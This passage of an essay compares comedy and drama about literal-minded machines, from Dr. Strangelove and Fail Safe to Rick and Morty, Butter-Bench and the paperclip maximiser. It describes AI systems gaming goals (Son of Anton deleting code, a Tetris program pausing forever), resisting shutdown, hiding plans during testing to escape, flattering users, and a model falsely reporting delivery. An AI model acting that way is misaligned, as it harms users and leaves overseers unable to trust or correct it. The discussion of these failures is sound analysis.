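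Like Amelia Bedelia, Guano applies a good rule where any sensible person would set it aside. Kong, by contrast, has understood his orders correctly. His superiors deliberately took away his discretion, because a pilot who uses his own judgement could fall for a fake recall. Making the system this literal also left it unprotected against a different kind of mistake.

### Why Kubrick stopped writing a serious film

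Kubrick gave his fullest explanation for making *Dr. Strangelove* a comedy in interviews with the critic Joseph Gelmis in 1968 and 1969. In Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick says he began the script as a serious treatment of accidental war. As he tried to imagine how things would really happen, he kept discarding ludicrous details, telling himself, "I can't do this. People will laugh." After a month or so he realized that these details were the most truthful ones. He decided to write a "nightmare comedy" in which the biggest laughs would come from the attitudes that make nuclear war possible.

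His research pushed him the same way. By the time he made the film, he had read about 70 books on the subject and talked to strategists such as Herman Kahn, who used the word "megadeath" for a million deaths. Ebiri reports that Kubrick told the novelist Joseph Heller that incongruity is one source of laughter. His example was sitting in a room with a man whose wall chart refers to "tragic but distinguishable postwar environments". Schopenhauer would have recognized the joke, since the phrase may be accurate but refers to millions of deaths.

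Accounts differ on when Kubrick changed his mind. In *Notes from the War Room* (1994), a memoir republished by Criterion, the film's third writer, Terry Southern, recalls Kubrick phoning him in December 1962 to say he had woken up that morning and realized that nuclear war was too outrageous for conventional treatment. The change probably wasn't that sudden. A *New York Times* report from the set, reprinted on the website Archivio Kubrick, places it earlier, when Kubrick and George were adapting the novel in New York. Ebiri describes Kubrick and his producing partner, James B. Harris, staying up late and laughing over an even earlier draft. When Kubrick later told Harris that he was making an actual comedy, Harris thought he would destroy his career.

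Kubrick was still afraid of war when he made Dr. Strangelove a comedy. During 1961 and 1962 he was so sure a war was coming that he made plans to move his family to Australia.

Kubrick's explanation also has a weakness. In *Newsweek*'s article on the film, which Archivio Kubrick also reprints, he asks how the president could ever tell the Russian premier to shoot down American planes, and says that it sounds ridiculous. But in *Fail Safe*, another director filmed almost the same conversation as tragedy. Henry Fonda's president talks to the premier over the same sort of telephone, and the scene isn't funny.

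Kubrick also had to decide how silly the film could be. He shot an ending in which the Americans and Russians throw custard pies at each other in the War Room, and cut it after a screening. He told Gelmis that the scene was farce and did not fit the satire in the rest of the film. He may also have cut it because the actors were visibly enjoying themselves, or because of a line in which General Turgidson, the president's top military adviser, announces that the president "has been struck down" in his prime. The film's editor said the line worried the studio, Columbia, which had scheduled the first test screening for 22 November 1963, the day of President Kennedy's assassination.

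Columbia put off the premiere until late January, and the filmmakers changed a line about a good weekend in Dallas to one about a weekend in Vegas. Both decisions fit the benign violation view well. People could laugh at the imaginary deaths of nearly everyone on Earth, but naming the city where Kennedy had really died was too close to be funny. The pies would have caused the opposite problem, because an audience laughing at a custard pie would no longer feel that anything was wrong.

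### What audiences and strategists made of the films

*Dr. Strangelove* was a hit, with about $9.2 million in ticket sales in the United States. *Fail Safe* got good reviews but earned only $1.8 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but Lumet's film clearly disappointed the studio. The gap doesn't show that people prefer to hear a warning as a joke, because Columbia released the comedy first, and Criterion's essay suggests that the earnest drama must have seemed out of date after it. Burdick and Wheeler's novel had also already reached a huge audience without any jokes.

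The armed forces disliked both stories. The Defense Department refused to help Lumet, who found so little footage of military planes that he had to keep reusing it. His film ends with a notice that, according to the department and the Air Force, their safeguards ensure that events like those in the story cannot happen. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes "SAC Command Post", a documentary the Air Force made to counter the novels and films and show that it controlled its bombers. The Air Force never showed it to the public, for reasons that still puzzle the National Security Archive.

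People who studied nuclear war for a living were kinder, especially to the comedy. Alastair Buchan, who ran the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, had recommended *Red Alert* to Kubrick. *Stanley Kubrick's doomsday machine and 'Dr. Strangelove'*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the magazine's own verdict on the novel as "one of the niftiest little analyses" of nuclear strategy. John Pike, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Lindley that one could learn everything about the subject from *Dr. Strangelove*, a claim Lindley calls only a mild overstatement.

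He makes an exception for the doomsday machine, which he finds unrealistic unless it stands for the two countries' ability to destroy each other. He finds close real-life parallels for much of the rest. In the film, Turgidson wants to follow up Ripper's attack with an all-out strike, and the president tells him that the United States never strikes first. Curtis LeMay, a real Air Force general, said that if he saw the Russians massing their planes he would destroy them on the ground. When Robert Sprague, who co-chaired a government committee on defence, objected that this wasn't national policy, LeMay answered, "I don't care, it's my policy."

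Critics were more doubtful about the thriller, and many rejected the idea that a technical fault could send out a false attack order. So the comedy has had the better reputation for accuracy, though this owes little to its being a comedy, since the plan, the code and the radio device all came from George's novel. Southern thought the film's greatest strength was the credibility this technical detail gave it.

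The film historian Thomas Doherty (2024), in *'Dr. Strangelove' Was a Nightmare Comedy. Time Forgot the Nightmare Part*, suggests that the film is so funny that its fear may have faded for viewers who didn't live through the period. McGraw and Warren listed distance in time as one of the conditions for finding a violation benign, so a satire about a present danger will tend to become less disturbing as the danger seems to recede. Splice Today's *Nuclear Bomb Squads of 1964* (2020) argues instead that decades of living with possible catastrophe have shown that Kubrick chose the right tone.

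### Four possible advantages of comedy

The comparison suggests that comedy might be better than drama at working without a villain, blaming everyone, dwelling on absurd procedures without losing the audience, and ending without a rescue or a lesson. *Fail Safe* is a hard test of this idea because it is a drama that also has no villain and ends with millions of people dead.

Of these two films, the comedy is the one with a villain, so the pair doesn't support the idea that comedy is better at doing without one. In Kubrick's film, Ripper starts the attack on purpose. In Lumet's, the cause is what *Time*, in its summary of the novel, calls "a little electronic device". The nearest thing to a villain there is Professor Groeteschele, a civilian adviser who coldly counts the likely dead and wants to exploit the accident with a full attack, but he didn't cause it and the president ignores him.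 Plenty of comedies need no villain, such as the one with Mickey and his broom, and the makers of AI thrillers in the 2010s often chose a machine with motives of its own. But they didn't have to, since Lumet had shown decades earlier that a thriller could work without a villain.

The comedy's villain is only part of the danger. Ripper shoots himself when soldiers capture his base, but Kong is still flying and the doomsday machine is still armed.

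The case for comedy is stronger when the subject is shared blame. In *Fail Safe*, the Soviet premier says the disaster was nobody's fault. The president disagrees: "We're to blame, both of us. We let our machines get out of hand." A thriller can blame everyone too, then, but only by having a character say so, and here that character is the most admirable person in the film. In *Dr. Strangelove*, Kubrick spreads the blame through the action. President Muffley approved Plan R and has forgotten what it says. The Soviet premier built a deterrent and kept it secret as a surprise, and his ambassador explains that the government chose it partly because it was cheap and people wanted washing machines. A thriller needs someone for viewers to care about, but Kubrick can make nearly everybody ridiculous without losing his audience.

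As with Mickey and his broom, the comedy may lead the audience to blame only the fools. In Lindley's reading of the film, two sensible precautions combine into a trap, which is harder to notice when a general is worrying about his bodily fluids.

Comedy's clearest advantage is in explaining procedure, though a thriller can make procedure gripping too. In perhaps the tensest scene in *Fail Safe*, the camera stays still on two men at a table with a telephone. The president talks to the premier while Buck, the president's interpreter, translates and tries to judge the premier's mood. But Lumet has to explain his system through a lot of earnest talk, and Frame Rated's *Fail Safe (1964)* finds much of the film didactic. Kubrick can explain his through jokes, as when the audience learns how Plan R works because Turgidson has to remind the president that he signed it.

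A serious film has to leave out whatever might get a laugh. If Fonda's president had lost contact with Moscow because somebody lacked change for the phone, the audience would have giggled and the tension would have gone. Yet missing change, forgotten phone numbers and obstinate guards are the kinds of problems that arise in real emergencies. Kubrick was discarding such details for the same reason until he gave up on the serious version. Leaving them out makes the system on screen look more dignified than a real one.

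A comedy can include true absurdities, but it has no good way to tell the audience which ones are true. A 2004 article reprinted by the Marxists Internet Archive argues that the plot of Dr. Strangelove, some of its dialogue and even its wildest characters closely matched real policies and people. Almost nobody in the audience could have known this in 1964, because the government kept nearly everything about the bomb secret. Viewers had every reason to assume that the authority Plan R gives a base commander was another of Kubrick's inventions.

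A drama can end without a rescue. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, the whole human race dies, with hardly a joke. *Fail Safe* has a partial rescue, because the president's terrible bargain works. He has an American general drop a nuclear bomb on New York to prove that the attack on Moscow was an accident, and everyone outside the two cities lives. *Red Alert* has a milder ending, because the last bomb misses and Atlantic City survives.

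Lumet gives the audience of *Fail Safe* a lesson. The president asks what they can say to the dead, and his interpreter, Buck, translates the Soviet premier's answer that, if they are men, they must say "this will not happen again." The two actors look almost straight into the camera. In *Dr. Strangelove*, nobody learns anything. The surface of the Earth is about to become uninhabitable for 93 years, so Strangelove proposes sheltering in mine shafts, with computers choosing the survivors and ten women for every man. Turgidson warns that the Soviets will have more shafts, which he calls a "mineshaft gap". Then the bombs go off while Vera Lynn sings "We'll Meet Again".

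Kubrick's ending is a better picture of people stuck in a way of thinking, but it is also easier to dismiss. In *Fail Safe*, two leaders promise to do better, so viewers can ask whether real leaders have. *Dr. Strangelove* leaves them with nothing to ask for. Comparing two films can't show which ending makes people more likely to act, which would take experiments on humour and persuasion.

### What the thriller does better

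Lumet's *Fail Safe* conveys grief much better than *Dr. Strangelove*. It opens with General Black, who will later bomb New York, waking from a nightmare and hugging his sleeping sons. Later, an American general talks by phone to a Soviet general who has left Moscow. He thinks of asking about the man's family but doesn't, and looks at a photograph of the wife and children in a personnel file. Near the end, the film cuts quickly between ordinary New Yorkers who have no idea what is coming, and each picture freezes as the bomb explodes. Criterion's essay calls the sense of tragedy in *Fail Safe* the "defining absence" of *Dr. Strangelove*. Bergson would have expected that absence, since he thought comedy requires a brief numbing of the heart.

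The decisions also carry more weight in *Fail Safe*. When Turgidson tells Muffley that they would lose "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops," the number is a joke about the way he talks. Fonda's president chooses a smaller number of deaths, but the audience knows some of the victims. His wife is visiting New York, and Black's wife and sons live there. When the Soviets stop jamming the radio, the wife of Colonel Grady, the lead pilot, begs him to turn back. He has orders to distrust any such message, so he flies on. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, a comparison of how the films treat technology, describes such soldiers as an extension of the faulty machine. Grady is as rule-bound as Colonel Guano with the Coca-Cola machine, but his obedience is painful rather than funny because he thinks his wife's voice is an enemy trick.

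Lumet makes his decision-makers competent, which is what makes the film most useful as a warning. The president is calm and decent, the interpreter is careful, and the Soviets cooperate after some hesitation. The Americans even help them attack the American planes. Moscow is still destroyed, so viewers can't comfort themselves, as they can with Ripper or Mickey Mouse, by thinking that a more sensible person would have prevented the disaster. Soares made a similar point to his audience at Google about well-meaning experts and very capable machines.

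Competence can also be unsettling to watch. In Fail Safe, Fonda's president correctly works out an exchange of cities that will kill millions of people, and he proposes it in his usual level voice. Criterion's essay describes something horrific in his manner, as though the system had absorbed him. Audiences laugh when Deep Thought announces forty-two in the same sort of voice.

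## Television comedies from Rick and Morty to Ann Droid

Kubrick had an hour and a half to explain his bombers, his radio device and his doomsday machine. A half-hour television comedy has a little over twenty minutes after the advertisements, usually split between two plots. A misread instruction suits this format because it can start the plot in one sentence, and viewers will still remember the instruction at the end.

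"Meeseeks and Destroy", a 2014 episode of the American cartoon *Rick and Morty*, is a good example. Rick Sanchez is a brilliant, selfish scientist who lives with his daughter Beth, her husband Jerry, and their teenage children, Summer and Morty. The family keep asking him to solve their small problems, so he hands them a gadget and goes off on an adventure with Morty.

### Two strokes off

The gadget in *Rick and Morty* is a box with a button that summons a blue creature called Mr. Meeseeks, who carries out one request and then vanishes in a puff of smoke. Rick tells the family to keep their requests simple, because Meeseeks are "not gods". Weber goes through the plot's six beats in *The joyful, existential dread of Mr. Meeseeks*.

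| Beat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | Jerry asks for help taking two strokes off his golf game. Summer wants to be popular, and Beth wants to be "a more complete woman" |
| Literal success | Summer and Beth get what they asked for, and their two Meeseeks vanish |
| First harm | Jerry can't improve and wants to give up. His Meeseeks, unable to vanish, becomes distraught |
| Failed repair | It summons a second Meeseeks to help, and soon they fill the living room |
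| Larger harm | Jerry goes out to dinner. The Meeseeks fight one another, then decide to kill him, and take hostages at the restaurant |
| Reset | Jerry knocks a tomato into a soup pot with a makeshift golf club, and the Meeseeks vanish |

StudioBinder's *Rick and Morty Meeseeks Script*, a guide for screenwriters, shows how the episode alternates between this plot and Rick and Morty's adventure. The first act ends with Rick and Morty facing a murder trial and Jerry surrounded by restless Meeseeks. Cutting away saves a lot of time, because viewers see one Meeseeks on the golf course, then two, then a crowd when the story returns to Jerry. A television editor can leave out most of the collisions, whereas Bergson's snowball had to hit the lady, the old gentleman and the window in turn.

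Rick's advice turns out to be misleading. Jerry tries to follow it with a short, modest and measurable request, but this is hard to fulfil because success depends on Jerry. Beth asks to be more "complete", which is so vague that a genie could have done something dreadful with it, yet her Meeseeks sits and talks with her over wine.

The Meeseeks also understand what Jerry means. They coach him well, watching his shoulders and encouraging him. One of them proposes the literal reading only after the coaching has failed, reasoning that they can't take two strokes off his game but could take off all of them by killing him. The genie in the malted joke went straight to the literal reading, so the episode is a better picture of specification gaming, where a program settles on whatever scores well and is easiest to reach.

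Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a half-joking blog post, describes a similar shortcut for a postal service. An AI told to minimize the average delivery time kills everybody, since dead people send no packages. The delivery time, like Jerry's score, improves because nobody is left to produce a bad result.

The Meeseeks press the button on their own initiative because they think more helpers will get the job done, whereas in *Fantasia* Mickey makes the extra brooms by panicking. The episode is much closer to the version Yudkowsky told at Stanford two years later, in which the broom builds other brooms. But the extra Meeseeks are useless because only Jerry can swing the club, and each one is a new creature that can't leave until he improves.

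At the end, one lucky shot with a tomato satisfies nearly all the Meeseeks, though it doesn't show that Jerry has taken two strokes off his score over eighteen holes. One Meeseeks, who calls himself a stickler, stays behind to check Jerry's short game.

Meeseeks will go to any length for one goal, but instead of being deadpan, they start out shrill and cheerful and end up haggard and desperate. One of them says, "Existence is pain to a Meeseeks, Jerry." Weber thinks fans sympathize with this slide from helpful to murderous. Jerry decides the whole thing is his fault, and viewers are probably laughing at him too hard to disagree. Nobody mentions Rick, who gave a dangerous device to people he knew were careless and then left the house, as the sorcerer did.

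### A machine that wants to be switched off

Some people who work on AI safety have taken the Meeseeks as a design suggestion. Soares's imaginary broom resists the axe because a chopped-up broom can't keep the cauldron full. A machine whose goal was to be switched off would have no such reason to resist. A post on Less Wrong, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, names the idea after the cartoon.

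*Shutdown-seeking AI*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), develops in detail the idea of an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, though it does not mention *Rick and Morty*. They propose obstacles to keep the AI from shutting down too early. In one example, the off button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people open the safe in exchange for useful work. If the AI secretly learns to hack, it will hack the safe open and switch itself off. Its owners then know that it had become dangerous, and it is no longer running.

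They also think such an AI would avoid the broom's endless extra buckets. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure of the shutdown, so it would have to take any extra precautions beforehand.

Slime Mold Time Mold gives the conditions for this to work, which can be written in terms of the effort of doing the task (*T*), the effort of the AI switching itself off without permission (*S*), and the effort of killing the user (*H*). The AI behaves well as long as *T* < *S* < *H*. Summer's Meeseeks has a low *T* and vanishes by the end of a school rally. For Jerry's Meeseeks, *T* rises with each missed golf swing, and *S* is effectively infinite because a Meeseeks can't vanish before the task is done. Once *T* is larger than *H*, killing Jerry is the easiest way for it to vanish.

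So the episode already contains the main objection to the proposal, which the Less Wrong post lists among its possible problems. The post also lists the risks that the AI might kill everyone to make sure nobody ever restarts it, and that it might suffer if it is conscious. Goldstein and Robinson concentrate on a milder danger, that the AI misbehaves so that people will switch it off. Asked for cute pictures of animals, it might produce disturbing ones. They reply that this failure is safe because the designers can start again with better obstacles, such as a shutdown so slow that misbehaving is no longer worthwhile. That is reasonable for bad pictures but less reassuring for a machine in the Meeseeks' position, whose first failure could be taking hostages.

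### Four more machines

*Rick and Morty* has two other well-known machines of this kind. In a 2015 episode, Rick leaves Summer in his flying car on an alien planet and tells the car to keep her safe. In a scene from 2014, he builds a tiny robot at the breakfast table to pass the butter. In *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019), a comedy about a struggling software company, the engineer Gilfoyle builds an AI called Son of Anton. *The Good Place* (2016–2020) is set in an afterlife staffed by Janet, an all-knowing assistant who looks like a woman and keeps explaining that she isn't one.

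| | Instruction | Reading | Escalation | Manner | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick's car | "Keep Summer safe" | Protect her body and ignore her feelings | It kills one man, cripples another, torments a third, then negotiates a peace treaty | Calm and slightly sarcastic | Rick, who blames Summer |
| Butter robot | Pass the butter | The intended one | None, but it despairs when it learns its purpose | Flat, then crushed | Rick, for giving a mind to a butter dish |
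| Son of Anton | Get rid of the bugs in some code | No code, no bugs | It deletes the software | Silent, while Gilfoyle explains in a monotone | Gilfoyle, who set the goal |
| Janet's off switch | Don't let people switch you off by accident | Beg anyone who comes near it, whatever their reason | She weeps and holds up a photograph of children she doesn't have | Cheerful again as soon as they step back | Her designers |

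Son of Anton is the closest match to a known failure. Gilfoyle suspects that it deleted the software because that was the most efficient way to remove the bugs, and he concedes that this is technically correct. Slime Mold Time Mold quotes a real counterpart from the list of specification gaming cases that DeepMind's researchers maintain, in which a game-playing program learned to pause *Tetris* indefinitely so that it would never lose. The show is also accurate about the uncertainty, because Gilfoyle says that a neural network is a black box and that they will never know for sure why Son of Anton deleted the software.

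Rick's car behaves like Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. When Summer objects to the killing, it switches to paralysis. When she rules out physical injury, it confronts a policeman with a copy of his dead son. Each objection removes one bad method and leaves the others. Unlike in Yudkowsky's example, Summer eventually rules out enough of them, and the car brokers peace between the planet's humans and its giant telepathic spiders. The only downside viewers see is an ice cream full of flies, which the treaty has somehow caused. Rick, who gave the order, scolds Summer for ruining ice cream and never asks or learns how many people his car hurt.

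Today's language models would seldom make the car's mistake out of ignorance. *Alignment is proven tractable*, another post on Less Wrong, argues that they mostly don't take requests literally as a genie does, and that they can often follow the spirit of a request or ask what somebody meant. Goldstein and Robinson describe an assistant sent to the corner store for milk. The store has run out, so the assistant buys milk elsewhere, sells it to the store and buys it back. Goldstein and Robinson think recent models have some common sense about such things, but they wouldn't rely on that alone for safety. The car isn't ignorant either. It can see that Summer is horrified but doesn't treat her horror as its responsibility, and a better grasp of language wouldn't change that.

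Janet is a poor match for Soares's broom, even though her begging for her life looks like what he predicted. The broom would protect itself because it has a job to finish, whereas Janet pleads because somebody built the pleading in as a safety measure. Between outbursts she calmly reminds people that she isn't alive and can't die. Both machines might say the same words to someone about to switch them off, who couldn't tell them apart by listening.

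### From a breakfast joke to a robot test

The butter robot understands what it is told. It asks what its purpose is, Rick says "You pass butter," and it looks down at its hands. Weiss reports in *Question your own existence with this adaptable Butter Robot* that the channel behind the show later helped make a working replica, and researchers also found a use for the scene.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, turned the scene into an experiment in October 2025. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot with a camera and a tray, and had them fetch and deliver butter around an office. Each of six models attempted six tasks five times. The best model completed 40% of its attempts, while people steering the same robot by remote control averaged 95%.

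One task was a fair test of literal reading. The robot already had the butter and was told to deliver it to the user, then return to its charger. To pass, it had to wait until the user had taken the butter, which nobody had told it to do. The models passed in 3 of 30 attempts. xAI's Grok 4 sent a message saying it had delivered the butter and left for its charger six seconds later. Grice would have said that "deliver" is pointless unless the other person receives the item. However, people controlling the robot passed this task only 67% of the time, so the unstated condition was either less obvious than the researchers thought or harder to act on through the control interface.

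The models did worse when the user had left the desk marked on the map. They should have noticed the empty chair and asked where the user was, but none of them did in 30 attempts, and the people always did. These models are now more than a year old, and five attempts per task is a small sample.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a way that no comic writer seems to have thought of. When told to pass the butter, it recognized the line from *Rick and Morty* and treated an ordinary order as an allusion. Instead of passing the butter, it recited the little robot's side of the conversation, said that it wasn't that robot, and offered to help with something else.

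During early development, when the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had stopped working, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of mock despair. It quoted HAL and wrote notes for a robot therapy session and lyrics for a musical about failing to dock. Sharrock and colleagues were worried at first but couldn't reproduce the episode in newer models. The most likely explanation is that Claude had read many jokes about unhappy robots, which would mean that comedy has begun to influence how AI behaves as well as warn about it.

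In a shorter account on Less Wrong, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the company says its robot can answer mathematics questions that nobody there can solve, yet keeps driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office. The researchers modelled a serious test on a joke, and the company calls the robot's actions "comically wrong".

The writers don't seem to have had any of this in mind. Justin Roiland, who created *Rick and Morty* with Dan Harmon, said he thought of Mr. Meeseeks during a frustrating writing session, when he suggested a character bursting in and shouting "I'm Mr. Meeseeks, look at me!" in an annoying voice. Harmon has admitted taking the rest of the idea from *Scud: The Disposable Assassin*, a comic book he had worked on. Scud, a robot from a vending machine, will self-destruct when it kills its target, so it cripples the target and keeps it on life support. Scud wants to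 survive, as Soares's argument would predict of a machine with something left to do, whereas the Meeseeks want to finish their task so that they can stop existing.

The other two shows did employ expert advisers, but the advisers' best-known contributions were on subjects other than AI. *The Good Place* consulted moral philosophers, and *Silicon Valley* had Stanford engineers work out the mathematics of its fictional file-compression software.

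### Minds that want to get out

The most admired AI dramas of the same years were about captivity. In the film *Ex Machina* (2015), the head of a technology company keeps a robot called Ava locked in his house and invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb to help her escape, kills her maker and leaves Caleb locked inside. In the television series *Westworld* (2016–2022), rich guests at a theme park rape and murder lifelike robots whose memories the staff keep erasing. Eventually the robots begin to remember and take revenge.

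The robots in *Westworld* are dangerous for reasons that any human prisoner would understand. A viewer could reasonably conclude that people should stop tormenting robots, and that this would have prevented the massacre. That conclusion doesn't fit the comedies. Nobody has mistreated Rick's car, which has no grievance and no wish to be free. It maims people because Rick asked it to look after his granddaughter, and nobody could have prevented this by being kinder to it. Son of Anton has even less of an inner life, yet it still deletes the company's software.

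The two genres overlap, though. Ava's maker reveals that escaping was the test he had set for her, and that he expected her to manipulate Caleb to do it. She can be read as a machine that met its objective more thoroughly than its designer intended. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a survey of AI on screen, includes a thriller and a comedy that each borrow from the other genre. In the thriller *WarGames* (1983), a computer nearly starts a nuclear war without any malice, because it can't tell a game from the real thing. The animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) has a revenge plot, in which a phone assistant takes over the world after its inventor discards it for a newer product.

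The dramas are better than the comedies at showing machines that conceal their plans. Ava hides hers from Caleb and from most of the audience until it has worked. Goldstein and Robinson list this kind of deception among the dangers that their own proposal wouldn't solve, because an AI that can plan might behave well during testing so that people will release it. Comic machines almost never hide anything. Rick's car explains what it is doing, and the Meeseeks shout "look at me!" The audience has to see a mistake to laugh at it, so hidden failures are hard to write as comedy.

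The weekly reset is a second weakness, at least for *Rick and Morty*. The Meeseeks disappear thirty seconds after taking hostages, and Jerry and Beth are free to go home. Nobody destroys the box, and later episodes bring the creatures back for more jokes. A viewer might learn that these devices go wrong every time, but could just as naturally learn that somebody always finds a solution.

*Silicon Valley* and *The Good Place* told continuous stories and made better use of repetition. In the last episode of *Silicon Valley*, the company has built Son of Anton into its network to make it more efficient, and discovers just before launch that the system can now break encryption. The engineers ruin their own product in public rather than release it. The earlier mistake with the deleted code foreshadowed this one, with the same AI and the same kind of goal but far less at stake. In *The Good Place*,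 each reboot makes Janet slightly more capable, and after some eight hundred of them she has developed feelings that nobody designed.

### The machines of 2025 and 2026

Literal-mindedness is no longer the only fault that comedies mock in machines. In August 2025, the American cartoon *South Park* broadcast "Sickofancy", in which a marijuana farmer, Randy Marsh, takes his business ideas to ChatGPT, which praises all of them. With its encouragement, he turns the farm into an AI company, which fails. His wife tests the chatbot with a deliberately terrible idea for a restaurant, and it praises that too.

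The six beats fit this episode fairly well, although the machine doesn't misread a word. Randy asks for an opinion and gets one. But anyone who asks a friend about a plan expects the friend to say if it is a bad one, and the machine ignores that unstated expectation. The joke was also topical, because OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for flattering users too much.

*Murderbot*, which began on Apple TV+ in May 2025, takes the motive from the dramas and makes it harmless. A security robot secretly disables the device that forces it to obey people. It is then free to kill everyone, but it mostly watches soap operas. Far from needy, it understands its clients well and finds them exhausting, but protects them anyway.

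The BBC's *Ann Droid*, from July 2026, returns to the older type. Diane Morgan, who wrote the series with Sarah Kendall, plays a care robot. Morgan had the idea after reading an article about robots looking after old people in Japan, according to Evangelicals Now's *Ann Droid* (2026). The series is set in 2029. Sue, a widow, has been in hospital after an accident. Her son wants to move out but can't afford a human carer, so he buys her a second-hand robot, whom she names Linda. The first episode had 4 million viewers in its first week, according to Moss's *Ann Droid season 2 tipped to be in development* (2026). Beyond The Joke's *Second Series For Ann Droid* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 7.6 million after 28 days and that the BBC had ordered a second series.

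Linda, the robot Morgan plays in *Ann Droid*, is thoroughly literal. Evangelicals Now finds "literalisms all over the place" and mentions robots that can tell when a woman is pregnant and then inform everyone she knows. Bennett (2026) praises Morgan's glassy eyes and the complete monotone in which she announces that she will lighten the mood with humour. Linda is deadpan but not an optimiser, since she goes to no terrible lengths to do her one job, keeping Sue company. She doesn't flatter anybody, yet Evangelicals Now calls her "oddly likeable". Her literal mistakes probably help, because they make her seem innocent, and Bennett notes her childlike naivety.

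Bennett recognizes in *Ann Droid* the romantic comedy formula, in which two badly matched people can't stand each other and then become close. Linda's blunders are therefore obstacles to a friendship, and they matter less as the series goes on, whereas Jerry's problem in the Meeseeks episode gets worse with every scene. Critics have mostly discussed the people. The Irish Times' *Ann Droid* (2026) describes the show as being about how readily society writes off the old, and Frost (2026), in *Why Diane Morgan's Ann Droid has a message that is truly poignant*, sees a story about finding connection when one needs it most.

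The series keeps danger in the background. Sue reasonably worries that the robot is spying on her. Bennett mentions that second-hand models like Linda had "pretty catastrophic teething problems", but these are over by the time the delivery driver wheels her in. According to Evangelicals Now, the series plays down the threat from technology, perhaps for practical reasons. It could hardly show the teething problems and keep its central friendship, since viewers would then want Linda out of the house.

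When somebody tells Linda to piss off, she asks where to. This makes her already old-fashioned as a forecast of 2029. Chatbots could explain the malted joke in 2025, so even a cheap refurbished care robot ought to cope with ordinary rudeness four years later. In Asimov's 1947 story, Nestor 10 obeyed a similar order from Gerald Black without asking for clarification.

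## The paperclip maximiser as thought experiment, game and joke

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he chose paperclips as an example of a goal no human would have. Frank Lantz turned this paperclip maximiser into a browser game in 2017. The thought experiment is probably the one idea from AI safety research that many outsiders can repeat as a joke.

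### Two short passages

The paperclip maximiser takes up very little of Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom writes that people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to be free. It could equally well want nothing but paperclips and resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that. Bostrom thus introduces the maximiser alongside a contented servant, and neither resembles Ava in *Ex Machina*, who wants to escape.

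A few pages later, Bostrom describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would then start converting first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom meant the example to show that intelligence and goals can vary independently, a claim researchers now call the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach an aim, and that skill doesn't determine the aim. He also explained why a cleverer machine wouldn't drop a silly goal. A mind judges every option by its current top goal, including the option of changing that goal. Suppose the maximiser expects to make a trillion paperclips if it stays as it is, and none if it turns itself into a machine that wants staples. It compares the two futures by counting paperclips, so it stays as it is.

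Bostrom meant this partly as good news, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that people always have one. Nobody writes such a goal into today's language models, so it isn't obvious how much of the argument applies to them.

The other lesson people draw from the maximiser, that almost any goal rewards gathering resources, is only implicit in the 2003 paper. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia entry from the forum Less Wrong, makes it explicit by describing an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of using up what people need to live. A rough calculation shows how little hostility this would require. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, enough for that many one-gram paperclips. All human bodies together have a mass of about 5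 × 10¹⁴ grams, less than a ten-trillionth of the total. The maximiser would gain almost nothing by using people as raw material, but its score subtracts nothing for doing so, and it would also make paperclips from the ground they stand on.

Giving the machine a nobler goal than making paperclips doesn't help much. An older version of the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry describes an AI that turns all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. Another AI tries to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The three machines have different goals but would compete for the same planet. There are exceptions, such as the shutdown-seeking AI that Goldstein and Robinson proposed, which would have little use for resources once it had shut down.

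### Why it had to be paperclips

According to the encyclopedia entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Nobody is tempted to defend paperclips, but if Bostrom's AI had consumed the Earth while curing cancer, readers might have argued about whether the cure was worth it or taken the story as a warning about medical research.

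They also make the story funny. Most of the incongruity comes from the difference in size between a paperclip and the universe, and Bostrom's wording adds to it. "Paperclip manufacturing facilities" sounds like a phrase from a business plan, and he uses it to describe the end of the world without changing his tone, much as Deep Thought announces forty-two. The example is also easy to see as harmless, in the way McGraw and Warren described, because it has no named victims and Bostrom's paper doesn't mention any people on the Earth when it turns into factories.

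That combination made the maximiser memorable but hard to take seriously. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* opens by conceding that, as doomsday scenarios go, this one "does not sound terribly frightening", and then calls it "apparently silly". Apologizing for the example like this loses some readers before they reach the explanation of its serious purpose.

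The story also changed as people retold it. Nobody in either of Bostrom's passages asks a machine for paperclips and gets too many. But *A game about AI making paperclips is the most addictive you'll play* (2017) presents the thought experiment as the question of what would happen if we asked a super-intelligent AI to make some, and adds that an AI with common sense might ask how many we want. In this version the maximiser is a literal granter, like the one in the bawdy tale from the *1001 Nights*, and the obvious remedy is to state a number. That might not be enough, since Soares's broom kept adding water to a cauldron of a definite size.

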